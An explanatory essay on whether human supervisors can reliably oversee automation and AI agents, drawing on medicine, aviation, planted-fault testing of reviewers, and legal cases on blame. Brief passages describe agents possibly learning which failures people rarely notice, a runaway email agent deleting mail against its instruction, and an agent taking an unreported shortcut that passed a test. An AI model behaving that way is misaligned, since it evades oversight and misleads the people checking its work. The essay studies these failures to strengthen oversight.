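The best-known recent evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations at four Polish centres from the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to point out possible growths. All 1,443 examinations were done *without* AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

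The patients' age and sex don't seem to explain the drop. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, reports that even with statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the centres introduced AI. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the centres did many more examinations in that period, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

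Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over years. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, called the result a surprise and speculated that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause, according to Rogelberg (2025) in Fortune. If doctors had got used to waiting for the AI's prompt, the problem would be attention more than lost skill. Researchers could test this by following the same doctors for some weeks without AI, since a habit should fade faster than a lost skill returns.

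Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls its results "a reassuring signal". The Polish study therefore gives hospitals good reason to measure unaided performance, but does not establish that AI makes doctors worse.

Aviation research suggests that some mental skills fade more than manual flying skills. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. Bainbridge had expected both physical and mental skills to decline, but supervisors of AI agents need almost entirely mental ones.

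### When a better machine makes a worse supervisor

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled the 18 experiments behind the disputed lumberjack effect, in which people cope worse with a failure when the machine normally does more of the work. The machine's reliability matters too. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. That does not mean a less reliable machine would be safer. In an invented example, a company replaces its machine with one that makes a tenth as many mistakes:

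| | Old machine | New machine, supervisor as alert as before | New machine, supervisor less alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 10,000 tasks | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Share the supervisor catches | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Mistakes that get through | 30 | 3 | 7 |

The new machine is much safer even with the less alert supervisor. But a company that assumed its supervisor would stay as alert as before would expect three mistakes to get through, when seven actually would. So after every large improvement in the machine, the company has to measure again what share of mistakes the supervisor catches.

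### Whether overseeing agents degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, messages and actions than its user can follow, so the user takes shortcuts. The user also does less of the underlying work and so gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it. Beginners may never gain that knowledge.

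Developers often train AI agents on people's approvals and ratings, which creates a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not consider. A tired overseer tends to approve whatever reads smoothly, so training may reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. An agent might also learn which failures people rarely notice.

The evidence for these claims varies in how directly it concerns agents:

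| Claim | Evidence | How direct it is |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers take shortcuts | In a 2026 study, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests | Direct |
| Overseers find it hard to stay engaged | Developers' own accounts, including a blog and a Reddit post | Direct but weak |
| Using AI reduces mental effort | Brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot | Analogy |
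| Skills decline over months | Colonoscopy and aviation | Analogy |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Related research on models that flatter users | A proposed mechanism |

The direct evidence shows that people oversee agents poorly, but "degrades" means that they get worse at it over time. To show that, researchers would have to test the same overseers before and after months of work with agents, and nothing Mitchell and colleagues cite does so. In the 1,053-tester study, refusals fell over a single session, but a tired reviewer may recover overnight. The essay study is also a weak analogy, since less brain activity during a task may only mean that the tool is doing part of the task.

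Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that the effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but it does not show that people cannot learn to oversee agents. Pilots, for instance, had to learn to supervise automation. According to *What Do We Tell Drivers* (Casner, 2019), cockpit automation prevented many common types of crash but created new ones, and a concerted effort to educate pilots followed.

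Others expect better explanations and records to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a machine too much. A clearer screen also doesn't help someone who is exhausted or doesn't understand the subject.

The remaining view is that well-aligned AI will need no human oversight. Supporters of oversight reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences is a poor way to align AI if those people have stopped checking its work. Their reply is convincing where developers rely on people's approval, but weaker where they use proofs or other automatic checks instead.

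### Practice, rotation, pauses and displays

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Some operators evidently wanted to, since Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching it to manual.

An experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite supports giving people brief periods of manual control. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people watch an automated engine display in a simulator while doing other tasks. For the first 40 minutes, participants caught few of the automation's failures. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation took over again, they caught significantly more failures. This shows that a short period of manual work can restore attention, but not that it preserves a skill for years.

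Operators need a simulator when practice on the real system would be dangerous. A simple one can teach them how a plant generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge suggests using rare faults that are known to the trainers but not to the trainees. Trainees then practise diagnosis instead of learning a fixed response. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence.

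Rotating people between tasks gives them a rest from watching. But if Bainbridge's figures are right, attention lasts half an hour and a new supervisor needs 15 minutes to understand what is going on, so half of each turn is spent catching up. The next supervisor could avoid this by sitting beside the current one for the last 15 minutes of the turn. This takes more staff time, so it makes sense only for dangerous work. For slower work, someone might review AI-written code in the morning and write code unaided in the afternoon.

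A built-in pause makes people think before they accept the machine's answer. For example, a doctor might record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared several such pauses, including a wait before the AI's suggestion appeared, with ordinary AI suggestions and explanations. The pauses reduced over-reliance, but participants liked them less. Designers should reserve them for important decisions, because users will look for ways around them if they are used everywhere.

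Displays should make the machine's state obvious. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus approaching Strasbourg apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had set a much steeper descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing 87 people. Gouraud and colleagues explain that the units appeared on the selection button, not on the display.

A machine can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly and an automatic valve keeps topping it up, the water level looks normal until the valve can't open any further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual changes and to fail obviously. In this example, the display should show how far the valve is open as well as the water level.

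### Four conditions for stepping in

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, set out four conditions for overseeing an agent effectively. They drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. The conditions also work as a checklist, and Summer Yue's runaway email agent is a useful case to try it on:

| Condition | What to check | Yue's agent |
|---|---|---|
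| Knowledge | Does the person know what the agent can do and how it fails? | She apparently did not expect a long session to erase her instruction |
| Observation | Can the person see what it is doing and make sense of it? | Yes, she saw the deletions happening |
| Control | Can the person restrict its tools, data and actions? | She relied on a written instruction and left it able to delete |
| Timely intervention | Can the person stop or correct it before the damage spreads? | Only from another computer |

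Passi and Singh find that developers focus on intervention because a pause button is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done.

A system can be hard to observe even when it records everything. Researchers asked a group of five agents to name the two US cities farthest apart from west to east among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take a person 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

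Checking only the answer can miss a serious error. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result passed the test, and the scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. With different flies, the same method could have given a wrong answer.

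A well-chosen display can make such checks quicker. Another task involved tracking flies' legs. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so the lead researcher plotted both and looked for lines that rose and fell in turn. If they did not, something had already gone wrong. Passi and Singh recommend this kind of selective display over showing every step. But no single check catches everything. This plot would still look plausible if the agent had attached every label one video frame late.

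### Testing with planted faults and rehearsals

A checklist can confirm that a person is able to step in, but finding out whether they do requires a test. Airports have long tested baggage screeners with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output in the same way. A reviewer who misses them would get a break, a different task or more training.

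Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An organisation that plants faults to test its reviewers can reduce this risk by telling them that it does so, and by revealing each fault as soon as the reviewer has decided. It must also make sure that a planted action can never run, even if the reviewer approves it.

Planted faults should be about as rare and as hard to spot as real ones. Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected a larger share of signals when signals were more frequent. So a reviewer who sees one planted fault in every 20 requests may catch a much larger share than a reviewer who sees one real fault in every 1,000. If an automated check reviews requests first, the planted faults should be the kinds that check misses, because only a person can stop those.

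The organisation should record three results:

- **Catch rate:** the share of planted faults that the reviewer stops.
- **Delay:** the time from when the fault appears to when the reviewer stops it. A catch that comes too late counts as a miss.
- **False alarms:** the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses.

Ordinary records can give an earlier warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend longer on complicated requests and ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and employers could misuse it to rate staff. Reviewers might also learn to leave requests open longer without reading them.

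Handovers need their own rehearsal. Suppose an agent stops after moving 4,000 of 10,000 customer records to a new database. The company could recreate that state on a copy of its systems, call the engineer on duty without warning and ask them to finish the job by hand. Before the engineer starts, the tester hides the screen and asks what the agent was doing, why, and what would have happened next. Wrong answers suggest that the engineer had lost track of the situation. If they answer correctly but then take the wrong action, they may lack the skill to do the job. The tester should measure the time to the first correct action, because people may respond quickly but wrongly. The company can then compare the slower engineers' times with the time available.

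### How many planted faults a test needs

Suppose a company wants to know how reliably a reviewer catches wrongful refunds. If it expects a catch rate of about *p* and wants an estimate within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

planted faults. For an expected rate of 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01, or about 62. Other questions need different numbers:

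| What the company wants to know | Planted faults |
|---|---|
| The catch rate within 10 points, if it is about 80% | 62 |
| The catch rate within 5 points, if it is about 80% | 246 |
| Whether the catch rate is above 90%, if the reviewer misses none | 29 |
| The same, if the reviewer misses one | 46 |
| Whether the catch rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, with an 80% chance of detecting the fall | 82 before and 82 after |

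A reviewer who catches 95% of faults would catch all 29 in the test only about 23% of the time, so the company should not treat one miss as proof of poor work.

If the reviewer handles 100 requests a day and the company plants one fault a day, planting 62 faults takes about three months. Planting five a day would shorten this to 13 working days, but the reviewer would see faults unusually often and probably catch a larger share of them than usual. Giving five reviewers one fault a day each would also take 13 days, but the result would measure the team as a whole and could hide one reviewer who catches almost nothing.

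Say the reviewer catches 50 of the 62, or 81%. The true rate is probably between 69% and 89%. If 8 of the 50 catches came after the agent had already sent the money, only 42 count, which lowers the rate to 68%.

The company can then decide whether that is good enough. If agents propose 20 wrongful refunds a month, a reviewer who stops 68% of them in time lets through about six. If six is too many, the company can lighten the reviewer's load, improve the display or provide more practice, and then repeat the test. If the rate stays too low, it should stop relying on the reviewer and set the agents' limits as though no one were reviewing the refunds.

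## Assigning responsibility for what happens

A company that keeps an unreliable human reviewer gets little protection from mistakes, but it has someone to blame when the reviewer misses one. In many automated systems, the machine now has the authority to decide, but the nearest person is still held responsible for the result, which they may have had little power to change.

### Pilots and air law

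US air law makes this arrangement explicit. Under federal rule Part 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it, however much of the flying the automation does. Amy Pritchett, the aerospace engineer who helped draw up the five requirements for allocating functions, said in a talk that a pilot can delegate authority to the automation and take it back, but "the human cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome" (Aerospace America, 2026).

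Under this rule, everyone knows before takeoff who will answer for the flight. But Pritchett complains that most automation cannot detect when it is reaching its limits and signal that it needs help, so pilots have to take over suddenly, as Bainbridge warned. Automation that reported what it was doing, and warned the pilot before it reached its limits, would give pilots more of the control that the law assumes they have.

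Accident statistics also make pilots look worse than they are. Technical malfunctions occur on about 20% of normal commercial flights, according to Pritchett, and crews usually deal with them quietly. The statistics leave out the malfunctions that pilots resolve.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

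One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it "primarily on human error" in a headline. The operators had cut back the emergency cooling, but they had to infer the water level from an indirect and misleading reading. Plant managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. The presidential commission described such wider causes, but still concluded that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

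The Air France 447 crash shows how certification rules can produce the same result. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over when it can't continue. By that standard, the autopilot did not fail when ice blocked the speed sensors, so the crew was the only part of the system that could have failed. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

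Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not see that it had malfunctioned, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer. After the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado in 2003, the military disciplined no one. Elish chose cases to illustrate an idea and studied press coverage more than court judgments, so the cases do not show how common the pattern is. Elish expects it mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when people want an explanation before investigators have one.

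### The Uber test driver

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking down. Elish reports that within days the local police chief said Uber "would likely not be at fault". Two months later, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's original automatic brakes, which would probably have stopped it in time.

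In its 2019 final report, the National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and failing to deal with their complacency. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

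The driver was at fault, since the driver's only job was to watch the road. But decades of research on vigilance had shown that people are bad at this, and Uber had removed both the second person and the backup brakes. The criminal case dealt only with the driver's part in the death.

### Experiments on whom people blame

In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published experiments in which people read about invented crashes and judged how much each party was to blame. In each crash, two drivers shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian, and either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether person or machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

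However, in 2021 Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers for mistakes in similar situations.

People may judge a machine harshly when it acts alone but shift some of the blame to a human supervisor if there is one, which would reconcile the results. That would give developers a reason to keep a supervisor even if the supervisor can't prevent mistakes. The experiments did not test this explanation directly, and people who read a short story may judge differently from a jury that hears weeks of evidence. Awad and colleagues nevertheless worried that juries would be too lenient towards faulty machines, and suggested that regulators set the safety standards for shared control.

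### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to divide the blame in one such case. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S in Key Largo went through an intersection at about 62 mph while its driver bent down to look for a dropped phone. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside a parked SUV. The Tesla hit the SUV, killing Benavides Leon and severely injuring Angulo. The car had Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road.

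The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more controls. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists them:

- a geofence, which would have prevented the driver from using Autopilot in that area;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

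Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that on 1 August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group that supports Tesla, says the jury assigned the other 67% to the driver, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $42.6 million, to which the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore has to pay more than five times its share of the compensation, because punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant rather than repair a loss.

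Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also argues that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause false stops and rear-end collisions. The Washington Legal Foundation objects that the case went to trial on strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, while punitive damages require serious misconduct. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

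The point about the accelerator is a good reply to the claim about braking but a weaker one to the claim about the geofence, which would have applied before the driver dropped the phone. Nobody can know, though, whether the driver would have behaved differently without Autopilot. If the verdict stands, a company cannot count on a careless supervisor to take all the blame when its own design made carelessness more likely or more dangerous.

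### The responsibility gap

In the Uber and Tesla cases, people could point to things that someone should have done differently. Andreas Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher, asked what happens when nobody has done anything wrong. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues as follows:

1. People can justly hold someone responsible only if that person had control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
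2. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions settle who had control. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

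One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had adapted to the building after installation. The manufacturer also cannot promise a version that never makes such mistakes, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

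The last step of the argument is weak because anyone who installed the lift could predict that it would sometimes strand somebody, even if nobody could predict that it would strand this executive on this day. They could have added a rule that no one waits more than five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warning of the dangers. Responsibility can therefore rest on the decision to sell or use the machine, even if no one controlled the particular action.

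### Assigning duties in advance

A company can close much of the gap in responsibility by assigning duties before anything goes wrong. With a lift, for example, it can name who must test it, who must set the maximum wait, and who must respond when a passenger presses the alarm. If one of them neglects their duty, others can blame them for that without showing that they could have predicted the exact failure.

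Some harm will remain even if everyone does their duty. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept this, because bridges also sometimes collapse when no one is to blame. In their view, society may tolerate such cases if engineers have made the risk as low as technology allows and have also minimised it for each person exposed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but people disagree about the standard for AI.

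People could also accept responsibility voluntarily, as Nyholm and Lang propose for medical AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Doctors, hospitals and developers would take on some moral responsibility for harm even when they are not strictly to blame. This could give patients someone to turn to, but only if those with the most to lose agree to it. Matthias later said that closing the gap means tackling large technology companies and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule", according to The Irish Times (2023).

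Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are at least four gaps, and that they can arise even if the machine does not learn. A large organisation can spread a decision over so many people that none of them controls it. The first three columns below follow their analysis, and the last gives remedies that fit the causes they describe:

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
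| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | A crash that no individual could predict or prevent | Clear duties of care, set in advance |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to the people affected | A doctor who cannot explain an AI's diagnosis to the patient | Explanations that the doctor can understand and discuss |
| Public accountability | An official who can justify a decision to the public | A benefits agency whose contractor will not reveal how its software works | Contracts that give the agency and outside reviewers access |
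| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | Engineers who consider only the technical benefits | Training, time and the authority to object |

A remedy for one gap may do nothing for the others. If the law makes a manufacturer pay for every injury, an injured patient gets compensation but still has no explanation. An explanation from the software doesn't help a benefits claimant if no official has to defend the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "solutionism" to expect a single technical or legal fix to close all four gaps. They propose instead designing the whole system of people and machines for meaningful human control. This approach covers more of the problem but is harder to turn into a list of duties.

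### Measuring the person's share of the outcome

Before making a supervisor responsible for outcomes, a company should check how much the supervisor affects them. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a result. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a result that is certain. The person's share is the part of the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known:

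share = H(outcome | machine) ÷ H(outcome)

Suppose an AI recommends approving half of loan applications and rejecting the rest. A bank employee makes the final decision and overrides 5% of the recommendations, reversing as many approvals as rejections.

1. Approval and rejection are equally likely, so H(outcome) is 1 bit.
2. Once the advice is known, the outcome matches it with a probability of 0.95 and differs with a probability of 0.05. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05), or about 0.29 bits.
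3. The employee's share is 0.29 ÷ 1, or 29%.

| How often the employee departs from the advice | Employee's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1% of the time | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that classifies targets and find that the person's share is often low, even when the person makes the final decision. Their model gives the same share to a person in the loop and a person on the loop, because both have the last word. The model leaves out time pressure and fatigue, which could make the two positions very different in practice. It also assumes that the person knows how good the machine is and that the machine's performance stays constant.

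### What the measure leaves out

A causal share does not measure how much blame a person deserves. The employee who reaches 100% in the table could be deciding by coin toss. An employee who always did the opposite of the machine's advice would have a share of zero, because the advice would predict every outcome. An employee who studies each application and rightly agrees with the machine also scores zero, as does one who clicks "confirm" without reading, although their conduct is morally very different.

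The measure is an average over many cases, so it is a poor guide to any single case. A reviewer who overrules the machine once in a thousand cases has a tiny share of the responsibility overall but may be entirely to blame for that one decision. The result also depends on which cases the company counts. If it counts only an agent's requests for permission, the machine's output is always "do this" and explains none of the variation in the final decisions. The reviewer's share would then be 100%, even if they approved 97% of the requests without reading them.

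The remaining share of responsibility does not belong to the machine in any moral sense, because people chose the machine, its training and its limits. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from role duties and from legal and moral responsibility, and note that the law may hold a person fully liable for an outcome they barely influenced.

The measure is still useful as a warning. If a job description makes a reviewer responsible for every outcome but their measured share is close to zero, the company should find out why. It can plant faults to check whether the reviewer is careful and the machine is good, or whether the reviewer has stopped checking. If the reviewer lacks the information or power to disagree, the company should provide it or move the responsibility to someone else.

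### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves responsibility away from the person in the driving seat. It creates a role called the user-in-charge, someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The user-in-charge does not commit an offence arising from the way the vehicle drives.

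The user's immunity can continue briefly after a handover. Suppose a car drives too close to the vehicle ahead and then returns control to the user. If the system's driving causes a collision, the user is still protected, provided that they drove as well as a careful and competent driver would after taking over. This prevents a last-moment handover from making the user responsible for the system's mistake.

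The responsibilities that remain fall to several parties:

- Each vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for the way it drives. A public register names this company, according to the law firm SHMA.
- The user-in-charge remains responsible for roadworthiness and maintenance, and for taking over when the car issues a transition demand, PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) explains.
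- A licensed operator oversees any vehicle that drives with no user-in-charge.
- Insurers compensate victims under an earlier law from 2018, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* notes. They can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims do not have to wait for that dispute to end.

A regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation, and the company commits an offence if it withholds important safety information, but it does not take over the driver's criminal liability. A death that might have sent a careless driver to prison may therefore lead only to a fine, so part of the culpability gap remains.

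The Act also does not protect people who supervise less capable systems. A British driver using a system like the one in the Key Largo crash would still have to watch the road and would be liable for the driving. The Act makes it an offence to market driver assistance as self-driving, since buyers who believed the claim might stop watching. The government aims to implement the Act fully in 2027, according to Carrilho, so nobody yet knows how well the arrangement works.

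### An assignment for a refund agent

No comparable law divides responsibility for most AI agents, so companies have to divide it themselves. Passi and Singh criticise developers who leave responsibility to the user. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, for example, it told users that "you're always in control". Passi and Singh would divide responsibility between the developer, which determines whether people can inspect and steer the agent, and the deployer, which determines whether they have the time and authority to do so.

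A deployer should not expect to pass responsibility to the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

The agent that refunds a shop's customers, with caps of £50 a refund and 20 refunds an hour, is a convenient case to work through:

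| | Decides | Can stop | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer:** the company that builds the agent | How the agent works, which tests it must pass, and what the instructions say about known failures | A faulty version, by withdrawing it from every shop | Defects in the agent, and known failures it did not disclose |
| **Deployer:** the shop, through its head of customer service | Whether to use the agent, the refund rules and caps, and the supervisor's workload | The whole refund service | Correct treatment of every customer, working limits, and enough time and training for the supervisor |
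| **Supervisor:** the duty manager | Requests above £50 and those that trigger an automatic pause | The agent's access to payments, from a phone, without asking anyone | Their own decisions, and a response to each alert within 15 minutes |
| **User:** the customer | Whether to ask for a refund, and what to tell the agent | Their own request, by withdrawing it or asking for a person | The truth of what they tell the agent |

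Each entry in the last column has to match something the same party can decide or stop. The manager is not responsible for every refund the agent makes, because most never reach the manager. To add that responsibility, the shop would first have to show the manager each refund and allow time to check it.

The shop should test its assignment of responsibility against possible failures before it starts using the agent. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent refund the wrong orders, and an alert reaches the manager after an hour. If the caps work, the agent will have paid out at most £1,000 by then. The shop bears that loss at first and can claim it from the developer if their contract allows. If the manager ignores the alert for another two hours, the agent can pay out £2,000 more. The manager is responsible for what it pays out from 15 minutes after the alert, unless the shop had also put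 them in charge of three other systems that were failing at the same time.

Suppose the caps were set but never connected to the payment system, as at Knight Capital. The head of customer service is accountable for the larger loss, because the shop was responsible for making sure its limits worked. The developer shares responsibility if its software reported that the caps were active.

Finally, the agent might wrongly refuse a refund because of a fault that nobody could reasonably have found. The shop still owes the customer the money and an explanation, since it chose to use the agent and benefits from it. But nobody neglected a duty, and the shop should not discipline the duty manager just for being on shift.
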